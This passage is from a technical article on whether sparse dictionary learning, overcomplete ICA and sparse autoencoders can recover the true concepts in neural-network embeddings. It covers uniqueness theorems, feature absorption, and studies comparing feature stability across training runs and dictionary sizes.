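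Second, the method may use too many atoms, which matters because nobody knows how many concepts a network has. Suppose the 100 true atoms form a 10 × 10 grid and the active sets are its rows and columns. Any dictionary of 120 atoms that explains the data with ten active atoms per input must contain at least 80 of the true atoms. The same theorem guarantees none if the atoms lie on a circle and each active set is ten neighbours, because each atom then belongs to ten active sets instead of two.

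*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* uses its intersection theorem to prove a version for unlimited data. This version requires a linear encoding, a spark above 2s and a distribution of codes that covers all s-sparse codes, so that every set of s atoms is active together with positive probability. The dictionary is then identifiable up to order and scale. The probabilities may be very unequal, so concepts can be strongly correlated, but every combination of s concepts must sometimes occur.

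These theorems establish that a dictionary is correct if it reconstructs the data sparsely enough, but not that training will find one. Hillar and Sommer note that the usual algorithms solve a non-convex problem for which convergence is hard to prove. They also describe a case in which the learned components could be compared with the outside world. Electrodes in a rat's hippocampus pick up mixed signals from many neurons that respond to different places, and researchers had considered these signals largely uninformative about the rat's location. Sparse dictionary learning separated the signals into components tied to particular places, which together covered the rat's whole environment.

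### Independent components without an inverse

Independence can also identify a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. If the components are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two atoms are parallel, then the distribution of the embeddings determines the atoms up to order and scale.

We can see where the information comes from in the function ψ from the proof of Comon's theorem. For an embedding e = Dz, the function depends on a vector t, and its matrix of second derivatives is

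ψ₁″(a₁ · t) a₁a₁ᵀ + … + ψ_K″(a_K · t) a_Ka_Kᵀ

Changing t changes the weights in this sum but not the matrices a_ia_iᵀ. By collecting the sums for many values of t, we can find the space these matrices span and then search it for matrices of the form aaᵀ. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) recovers the matrices a_ia_iᵀ instead of the atoms themselves. It requires these matrices to be linearly independent, so there can be at most d(d + 1)/2 of them, or 295,296 when d = 768.

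Meeting this limit doesn't ensure success. In the plane it allows three atoms, but their matrices span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so every direction passes the search and only higher derivatives can distinguish the atoms. If the components are symmetric, even fourth derivatives at t = 0 are not enough, because they supply five numbers while three atoms have six unknowns, an angle and a kurtosis each. Estimation then needs averages of even higher powers, which are very sensitive to outliers.

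Gaussian components do more damage here than in ordinary ICA, where a single one is harmless. Suppose the component on a₃ is Gaussian with variance one, and z₁ contains an independent Gaussian part with variance 0.5. The Gaussian contribution to the embedding has the covariance matrix

[[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

A Gaussian component along (1, 0.5), together with a Gaussian part of variance 0.25 in z₂, has the same covariance matrix, so we can't tell from the data whether the third direction is (1, 1) or (1, 0.5). In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) give the exact condition under which a mixing matrix is identifiable, and a condition for generic mixing matrices that depends on the numbers of components and dimensions.

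Even if we know D exactly, we can't determine the components of an individual input, because D has no inverse. We can only choose a plausible code. If the components have independent Laplace distributions with the same scale, the most probable code is the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. For the embedding (2, 1), this is again (1, 0, √2), which may be wrong. ICA with more components than dimensions can therefore find the correct concept directions but still assign an input the wrong concept values.

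### How a sparse autoencoder computes a code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and a fast way of computing codes at the same time. Its encoder multiplies the embedding by a matrix W, adds a list of biases b and replaces negative results by zero, an operation called ReLU. Its decoder rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of atoms, the columns of a matrix V:

c = ReLU(We + b)

ê = Vc

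Training minimises the average of

‖e − ê‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of c)

The atoms need a fixed length, or the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms. Even with fixed lengths, the penalty makes the codes too small. For a single active atom of length one and true weight w, the code c that minimizes the loss (w − c)² + λc is w − λ/2. Chen and colleagues list this shrinkage among the drawbacks of the penalty. TopK autoencoders avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the code, but the user must choose k.

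Classical sparse coding solves a search problem for every embedding. The SAE's encoder takes a single step, and this can be too little even when the code is unique. Return to "red", "round" and "tomato", with one atom active at a time and positive weights. The spark guarantees a unique code. Now try to build a ReLU neuron that detects only tomatoes. To stay silent for faint and strong red alike, it needs a bias that isn't positive and a weight vector w with w · a₁ ≤ 0. To ignore round, it needs w · a₂ ≤ 0. But then

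w · a₃ = (w · a₁ + w · a₂)/√2 ≤ 0

so the neuron is silent for tomatoes too. No training method can remove this obstacle, because it lies in the architecture. A TopK encoder with k = 1 handles the example correctly if it uses the atoms themselves as the rows of W, since each embedding has its largest inner product with its own atom.

### Recovery proofs for sparse autoencoders

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no biases and no penalty on the code. It assumes that the components are independent and identically distributed, each zero with probability S and positive otherwise, and that overlapping atoms form simple patterns, such as opposite pairs or regular polygons. Under these assumptions, the transpose of the true dictionary is an optimal encoder, apart from the order of the neurons and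 any unused ones. An SAE with this encoder has the correct atoms, but its codes generally differ from the true component values.

In one example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the components are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The second and third nearly cancel, so the embedding is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). In this code, the second component, which was the strongest, is weaker than the first, and the third is zero. The error isn't really a flaw in the SAE, because the true components and the returned code produce the same embedding, and no method given only that embedding could tell them apart.

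The paper's second example has three atoms at angles of 120 degrees and the components (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The three atoms add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every component doesn't change the embedding. The sparsest non-negative code is therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0), which a full search would find. The SAE's one-step encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The embedding loses the 0.3 shared by all three components, and the encoder also loses the second component and shrinks the first from 0.4 to 0.3.

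Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where S approaches 1. In that limit, almost every input with an active component has exactly one, so no other component interferes with it. If the number of neurons equals the number of components, this solution is also unique up to order. For this limit, they need only assume that no two atoms have a positive inner product.

The limit is far from ordinary conditions. With 1,000 components that are each active in one input out of 1,000, about 42 per cent of the inputs with any active component have at least two. This share falls to 0.5 per cent only when each component is active in one input out of 100,000, and then 99 per cent of inputs have no active component. The condition on the inner products is also restrictive, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive inner products with one another. The theorem therefore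 covers at most twice as many concepts as dimensions.

The SAE's loss doesn't penalize these errors because it measures ‖Dr‖², the error in the embedding, instead of ‖r‖², where r is the error in the code. In the first example r = (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖r‖² is 1.28, but Dr is zero. Cui and colleagues therefore propose weighting each coordinate of the embedding separately in the loss, with lower weights for coordinates that mix more concepts. They report that this makes the learned features significantly easier to interpret. However, reweighting can't help in the first example, because the SAE already reconstructs every coordinate perfectly.

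Chen and colleagues instead change how the SAE learns. Their method, bias adaptation, adjusts each neuron's bias during training to control how often the neuron is active. This enforces sparsity without a penalty and prevents neurons from becoming permanently inactive. They prove that the method recovers every true atom and describe this as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. The guarantee applies to the solution that training reaches, whereas Cui and colleagues describe the minimum of the loss.

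The guarantee assumes a statistical model in which each embedding is a weighted sum of at most s atoms with non-negative weights. The number of atoms may exceed d but must not grow faster than some power of d. The dictionary and codes must also satisfy an identifiability condition, since the same data can otherwise have several factorisations. The proof assumes a wide network with a good starting point and analyses a simplified version of training.

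For real language models, Chen and colleagues developed a variant that adapts the biases in groups of neurons, and tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error and learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. Neither result shows that these are the true features, because nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model or whether its embeddings follow the statistical model.

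### Concepts that occur together

Real concepts often occur in fixed hierarchies, which violate the conditions for a unique dictionary even when there are enough dimensions. Suppose a network encodes "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so dogs have the embedding (1, 1), other animals have (1, 0), and (0, 1) never occurs. In Garfinkle and Hillar's terms, every active set that contains "dog" also contains "animal", so the data don't determine the atom for "dog".

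An SAE can use the true atoms or replace the second by (1, 1)/√2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every embedding exactly.

| | True atoms | Atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for another animal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for a dog | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Active atoms for a dog | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of weights for a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

The false dictionary is sparser by either measure, so training favors it. A one-step encoder can also compute it, using the rows (1, −1) and (0, √2). The neuron that appears to mean "animal" then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs, because the "dog" atom already includes "animal". Researchers call this feature absorption. Switching off the "animal" neuron to remove the concept therefore leaves it in place for every dog.

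A weaker correlation can cause a similar error when the sparsity limit is wrong. Take two perpendicular concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sometimes occur together as (1, 1). Suppose a TopK autoencoder has two atoms but may use only one per input, although the true limit is two. If the second concept occurs alone no more often than the first, the best solution keeps the first atom at (1, 0). The other atom must serve both (0, 1) and (1, 1), so it settles between them. Its angle t from the true direction satisfies

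tan 2t = 2q/(1 − q)

where q is the share of the second concept's inputs that also contain the first.

| Share of inputs with both concepts (q) | Error in the second atom's direction |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.6° |
| 10 per cent | 6.3° |
| 50 per cent | 31.7° |
| 90 per cent | 43.4° |
| 100 per cent | 45° |

The formula doesn't include the concepts' overall frequency. Two rare concepts that occur independently seldom coincide, so their atoms are nearly correct. But if half the inputs that contain the second concept also contain the first, the second concept's atom is off by 32 degrees, however rare both concepts are.

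More data would not help, because the wrong atom reconstructs the embeddings better. When the three kinds of input are equally common, the true atoms leave an average squared error of 0.33 under this limit, and tilting one of them reduces it to 0.13. A larger dictionary doesn't help either. With a third atom, the SAE can reduce the error to zero by storing (1, 1)/√2, which makes the co-occurrence of two concepts look like a third concept.

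If the limit is too high, wrong atoms can fit the data as well as the true ones. For example, an autoencoder allowed two atoms per input can reconstruct the data perfectly with any two atoms that have all the embeddings between them. Comparing reconstruction errors doesn't identify the right limit either, because allowing more active atoms never raises the lowest achievable error, whether or not the atoms are correct.

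## Whether separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same concepts

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real network, so we can't score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against it. We can measure how stable an SAE's dictionary is across training runs, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a prerequisite for recovery.

A method can be stable without recovering the true components, as the earlier example of always returning the coordinate axes showed. This can also happen with methods that learn from the data. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on embeddings from the vision model DINOv2. The most stable was convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that builds its atoms from averages of data points. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with their counterparts in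 another run, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE. But it detected known objects in collages less accurately than the TopK SAE did (76 per cent against 81).

A dictionary can also contain the true atoms and still look unstable. In a synthetic test in *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), 80 true atoms generated the data and the SAE had 160 atoms. The learned atoms that best matched the true ones had an average cosine of 0.95 with them, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the spare atoms, which allow several good matches for a true atom, so different runs can learn different ones. The two averages also cover different atoms, the best 80 in the first and all 160 in the second.

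### Measuring agreement

An SAE lists its atoms in an arbitrary order, so a comparison first has to pair them up. The usual tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Researchers then summarise the result in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures:

- the average, over all atoms, of the highest cosine with any atom of the other run
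- the share of atoms for which this highest cosine exceeds 0.7
- the share of features that the two runs have in common, where a feature is an atom together with the encoder direction that computes its weight. The pairing by atoms and the pairing by encoder directions must choose the same partner, and both cosines must exceed 0.7.

These numbers aren't interchangeable. If every atom had a cosine of 0.69 with its partner, the first measure would be 0.69 and the other two would be zero.

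Two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. In hundreds of dimensions, that is far closer than two random directions are likely to be, but the atoms may still be different. In the earlier example, the true atom for "dog", (0, 1), and its blend with "animal", (1, 1)/√2, have a cosine of 0.707. If one run found the true atom and another found the blend, the runs would count as agreeing.

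### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strictest measure. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

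Training more SAEs on Pythia-160M reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run misses understandable features that another run finds. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

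Song and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that researchers should make consistency a goal and report it routinely. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, paired features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. A language model also rated how similar the explanations of paired features were. Pairs with the highest cosine similarity scored 8.3 out of 10, and those with the lowest scored 1.7.

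The 0.80 is an average similarity, while the 42 per cent is the share of features above a threshold, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Song and colleagues also used half as many atoms, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues reported the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is an achievable score rather than a typical one.

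They argue that a TopK SAE meets the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem because it fixes the number of active atoms. The theorem applies only if the SAE also reconstructs every embedding exactly and the data contain enough combinations of atoms, which is unrealistic for a language model. In a synthetic test with the correct number of atoms and sparsity, the TopK SAE recovered the true atoms with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE.

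On real models, most of the evidence suggests that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty are more stable across training runs than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found this even at equal sparsity, and Fel and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.71 for ReLU SAEs on DINOv2, against 0.54 for TopK. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, partly because their ReLU SAE had many rarely active atoms, which lowered its average.

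The ReLU SAEs' stability has a drawback. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared types of SAE on GPT-2, all with 16,384 atoms. They call a feature stable if a similar atom appears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5 per cent.

| Type of SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
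|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about 60 active atoms, the ReLU SAE has many more stable features than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the embeddings less accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, does better on this trade-off. It explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active atoms and has more stable features.

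Allowing more active atoms makes TopK SAEs less stable, sometimes drastically. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports three training runs at each of three limits on Pythia-70M, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions. With 64 active atoms, 64 per cent of the features had a match in both other runs. With 128 the share was 56 per cent, and with 256 it was 3 per cent. At the limit of 256, most atoms were almost never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable. The classical theory also guarantees little at that limit, because a unique code with 256 active atoms requires a spark above 512, and the maximum in 512 dimensions is 513.

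### More training and more data

More training increases agreement, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

A user can't tell from the reconstruction error whether an SAE has reached this point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions that preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did. But only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

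Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data eventually learns the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof has four assumptions:

1. Both SAEs have the same objective.
2. The average loss on each sample converges to its true value.
3. Training gets close to the best solution for its sample.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features, up to order.

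More data can help with the second and third conditions but not the fourth, which is identifiability itself.

### Agreement built into the method

Fel and colleagues made SAEs more stable by restricting where the atoms can lie. In their archetypal SAE, each atom must be a weighted average of embeddings, with non-negative weights. Using a weight for every embedding would take too much computation, so they group the embeddings into 32,000 clusters and take weighted averages of the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each atom deviate slightly from its average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average cosine between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE (89.3 per cent against 89.5).

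Some of this agreement may come from how the dictionaries are initialised. The cluster centres stay fixed during training, and in the published pseudocode each atom starts at the centre with the same index, so two runs that use the same centres begin with identical dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem in a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The developers told them that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same random seed.

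The collages provide more independent evidence. Fel and colleagues made twelve collections of images, in which each image combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and passed them through pretrained vision models. Each SAE had exactly as many atoms as there were objects in the set. For each object, they chose the single concept and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2 embeddings, these predictions were right 94 per cent of the time for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent for both the TopK SAE and ICA.

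The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because if a collection has 20 objects and each image shows four, always answering "absent" is right 80 per cent of the time. That can't explain the archetypal SAE's 94 per cent, so restricting the atoms does seem to help recovery on these images. The restriction might not suit the true atoms as well in photographs, where no one knows the number of concepts.

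### Features that don't reappear

To find out which features are unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 64 active atoms, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs.

The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling more than meaning. Automatically generated explanations contained the word "substring" for 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4 per cent of the unstable features and 32 per cent of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 per cent accuracy from the explanation alone.

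The unstable features also had little influence. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the embeddings and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the unstable features being active less often. Switching off the stable features still worsened reconstruction and prediction much more.

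To build a more stable dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. In another experiment, additional training moved some features towards less stable directions, which may therefore help reconstruction even though other runs don't reproduce them.

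Different runs may differ because they find the same region of the embedding space but use different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 synthetic atoms in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each embedding was the sum of eight atoms. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic atoms almost perfectly in every run. Atoms from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across runs.

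The failure in the plane has the same cause as the one in the earlier planar example, where the atoms couldn't be identified if two were active at a time. Here, an average of 1.6 of the eight active atoms came from the plane.

It's less clear whether this explains GPT-2's unstable features. Their atoms effectively fill about 60 per cent of the embedding's 768 dimensions, or between 450 and 500, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. A random subspace of this size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of an average vector, so the subspaces from different runs would overlap considerably even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their model shows how instability can arise, but not that every unstable feature arises this way.

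Lim and colleagues tested six statistics that a user could measure in a single run to predict which features are stable. The best predictor was an atom's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. Features with more crowded atoms tended to be more stable, although the team had expected the reverse because atoms in a crowded region could be rotated into one another. If we pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one has the more crowded atom about 82 per cent of the time. How often a feature was active predicted stability correctly in only 61 per cent of such pairs.

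Crowding might make it easier to find an atom with a cosine above 0.7 by chance. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 between partners and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches are unlikely to be accidental. They could still be blends, though, because in the dog example the true atom and the blend are active for exactly the same inputs.

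Stability does depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable. Automatic explanations of these features still received high scores, so a high-scoring explanation doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

### The same atoms with different codes

Even if two runs find the same dictionary, their encoders may give the same embedding different codes. With the earlier atoms for "red", "round" and "tomato", one encoder could represent the embedding (2, 1) as (2, 1, 0), meaning red and round, and another as (1, 0, √2), meaning red and a tomato. Both codes reconstruct the embedding exactly.

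Nelson and colleagues prove a stronger result. There is a dictionary such that, for any continuous sparse encoder that uses all the dictionary's atoms, another continuous encoder is just as accurate but activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. Other dictionaries may still have unique codes.

A condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property, prevents it:

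(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The condition has to hold for every sufficiently sparse vector z, with some δ below 1. It means that multiplying by D roughly preserves lengths, so very different codes can't have nearly the same embedding. Suppose two codes z and z′ each reconstruct an embedding to within a distance r. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2r, and if the condition applies to the difference,

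‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2r/√(1 − δ)

With r = 0.1, the codes can differ by at most 0.28 when δ = 0.5 and by up to 2 when δ = 0.99. The two codes for (2, 1) violate the condition because D maps their nonzero difference, (1, 1, −√2), to zero.

Checking every set of atoms would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues use the approximate restricted isometry property. It requires the condition only for sets that matter for the data, which are formed by combining the active atoms of two independently drawn codes.

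Their main theorem applies to two SAEs that both satisfy this property and reconstruct nearly all embeddings to within a small error. The data must also be varied. For each atom, some pairs of codes must share only that atom, and the weights of the active atoms must vary enough. The dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs then agree up to order, sign and a small error, which shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error. Concepts in a fixed hierarchy, such as "dog" and "animal", don't meet the variety condition.

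The theorem shows that separately trained autoencoders agree, but not that they find the true components, and its assumptions are hard to verify on real embeddings. To estimate how well a set of atoms satisfies the property, Nelson and colleagues take the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms and average their squared distances from 1. For two atoms with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the average is c². But as they point out, δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1. With 40 active atoms per code, a set contains 80 atoms, and a single eigenvalue of zero, which would mean the atoms are linearly dependent, would add only about 0.013 to the average. The averages they measured on real embeddings were between 0.11 and 0.18, which doesn't rule out linear dependence.

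The reconstruction errors are also large. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the average squared error was 0.166 for embeddings of length one, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.4. Two codes could then differ by 0.8 under the bound above, even if δ were zero.

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. They first allowed negative weights, so that the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. They then added a penalty based on the average described above. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They compared codes by dividing the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in either.

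On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the combination raised the average cosine between matched atoms from 0.61 for the TopK SAE to 0.999, and the overlap between codes from 0.11 to 0.997. The comparison put the TopK SAE at a disadvantage, because the true weights were negative half the time and it can't use negative weights. The penalty contributed nothing here. Allowing negative weights accounted for most of the improvement in the atoms, and the five-step encoder for most of the improvement in the codes.

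The results on Pythia-160M were mixed:

| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine of atoms | Overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative weights | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 active atoms per input, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of them. Negative weights raise this to about 31. The penalty then lowers the overlap on Pythia-160M but raises it on DINOv2, from 0.52 to 0.59. The five-step encoder reconstructs best, but its codes are less stable than the TopK SAE's. No version improved both reconstruction and stability on real embeddings. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is now the main obstacle, since the same encoder works on synthetic data.

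### Larger dictionaries and common atoms

The comparisons so far keep the dictionary size fixed, but nobody knows how many atoms the dictionary should have. Earlier work found that a general feature in a small SAE often splits into several specific ones in a larger SAE, which suggests that the features depend on the chosen size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes instead that a true dictionary exists and that larger SAEs recover more of it.

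The first assumption is that e = Dz, where the dictionary D has M atoms, at most K of them are active at a time, and the weights z are non-negative. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for combinations of up to 2K atoms. Every set of K atoms must sometimes be active together, with sufficiently varied weights.

Classical uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues also covers rivals of other sizes. A rival dictionary that describes every embedding exactly must be the true one, apart from the order of its atoms, if any of these holds:

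- It has the same number of atoms and the same limit on active atoms.
- It needs fewer active atoms.
- It has fewer atoms in total and needs fewer than 2K active ones.

Saving even one atom therefore requires sometimes using twice as many at once. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words. If you always see a tree beside a pavement, a single word for the pair saves effort, but to describe a tree on its own, you then need a second word meaning "without the pavement".

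The hard part of the proof is showing that a rival with fewer than 2K active atoms can't have fewer than M atoms in total. The proof connects each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so reconstructing the group takes at least as many rival atoms. Peng and colleagues combine this with a limit on how many rival atoms a small group can use, and show that every true atom can then be matched with a different rival atom. The rival therefore has at least M atoms.

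The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries with the same sparsity, since one can always add unnecessary atoms. It also doesn't show that the true atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could treat a conclusion this strong as evidence against the assumption.

Real SAEs are probably too small for the true dictionary and only approximate the embeddings. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p_i be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms approximately recovers atom i if

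p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must have the correct sparsity limit K and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. No atom may depend completely on another, so each must sometimes be active without any given other one. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of atoms covered is proportional to √m. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, √m is 64, and for one of 131,072 it is 362. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and don't consider the bound tight.

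Another theorem allows hierarchies in which a parent concept is active whenever its child is. It guarantees that the learned features are active on nearly the right inputs, but not that their directions are right. The proof requires inputs in which the child's weight exceeds the parent's. In the earlier example, one such input is (1, 2), with "animal" at 1 and "dog" at 2. An SAE with the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 could reconstruct this input only by giving the first atom a weight of −1. Negative weights aren't allowed, so inputs like this rule out the false dictionary.

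### Tests across sizes and data sets

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE should also appear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that embed whole texts, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 90 million texts. In the 4,096-atom SAEs, 73 per cent of atoms for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When they matched features by the inputs that activate them, the shares were 60 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Nemotron.

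SAEs trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both texts. For pairs from five training sets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26 and 59 per cent of the atoms matched. For principal components, the share was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. Principal components are a weak baseline because those with similar variances rotate easily. Clustering or matrix factorisation would be a harder test, since Fel and colleagues found factorisation methods more stable than ordinary SAEs.

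The third prediction is about splitting. If a medium-sized SAE loses a general feature by merging it with more specific ones, the feature should return once the SAE has room for all of them. Peng and colleagues tested known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and found that recovery was best at the two largest sizes. For words beginning with "a", the general feature got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered. The dip vanished when they gave the smaller SAEs the same number of active atoms as the largest ones, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused the splitting in this case.

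### Useful decomposition or true features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the embedding space rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses. They also say that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger, whereas Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs converge on true atoms. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions do, because the percentage of features that SAEs have in common can fall while the number grows. For example, 42 per cent of 32,768 features is about 13,800, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,300, although the two percentages come from different language models and only illustrate the point.

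The studies also tested different things. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs of equal size, including their rarest features. Peng and colleagues tested whether the features of a small SAE, which tend to be common ones, appear in larger SAEs that offer more candidates for a match. They required only the atoms to match, and they used embeddings of whole texts. They list the internal layers of a language model as the natural next test.

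Separately trained SAEs can disagree even when true features exist. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, and a loss can have many local optima even when its best solution is unique. Some features may also be identifiable while others aren't, as in the synthetic model with twenty atoms in a plane.

Song and colleagues answer the pragmatic view by arguing that a stable decomposition is more useful, since researchers can reuse their interpretations from one run to the next. For some tasks, however, stability seems to make little difference. The four SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M recovered known concepts with almost the same accuracy, between 90.6 and 90.9 per cent, despite their very different overlaps between codes. Researchers may not need a reproducible dictionary to detect a known concept, but they do need one to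 claim that they have found the mechanism inside a model, because two incompatible mechanisms can't both be the true one.

Finding the same features in different models would be stronger evidence that the features are true. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 matching features, or 8 per cent, between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs when they required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, comments in source code and trade tariffs. With a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to 27,000. Such agreement is hard to attribute to the random seed, but correlations in the texts could still have led both SAEs to the same blends of true features.

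Peng and colleagues do find blends in their smaller SAEs. One feature in the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They use the features of the 131,072-atom SAE as stand-ins for the true atoms, and describe the blended feature's direction as a mixture of separate features from that larger SAE. They didn't train an even larger SAE to see whether those features would split too.

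## Recovery with labels, environments or paired examples

Methods that use only unlabelled embeddings can all return the same blend of two components. Recording something more about each example, such as which camera took a picture, or collecting the examples in pairs can rule out the blend. This information needn't include the value of any component. It helps by showing how the embeddings change when the components' distribution changes and the mixing matrix stays the same.

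### Two environments

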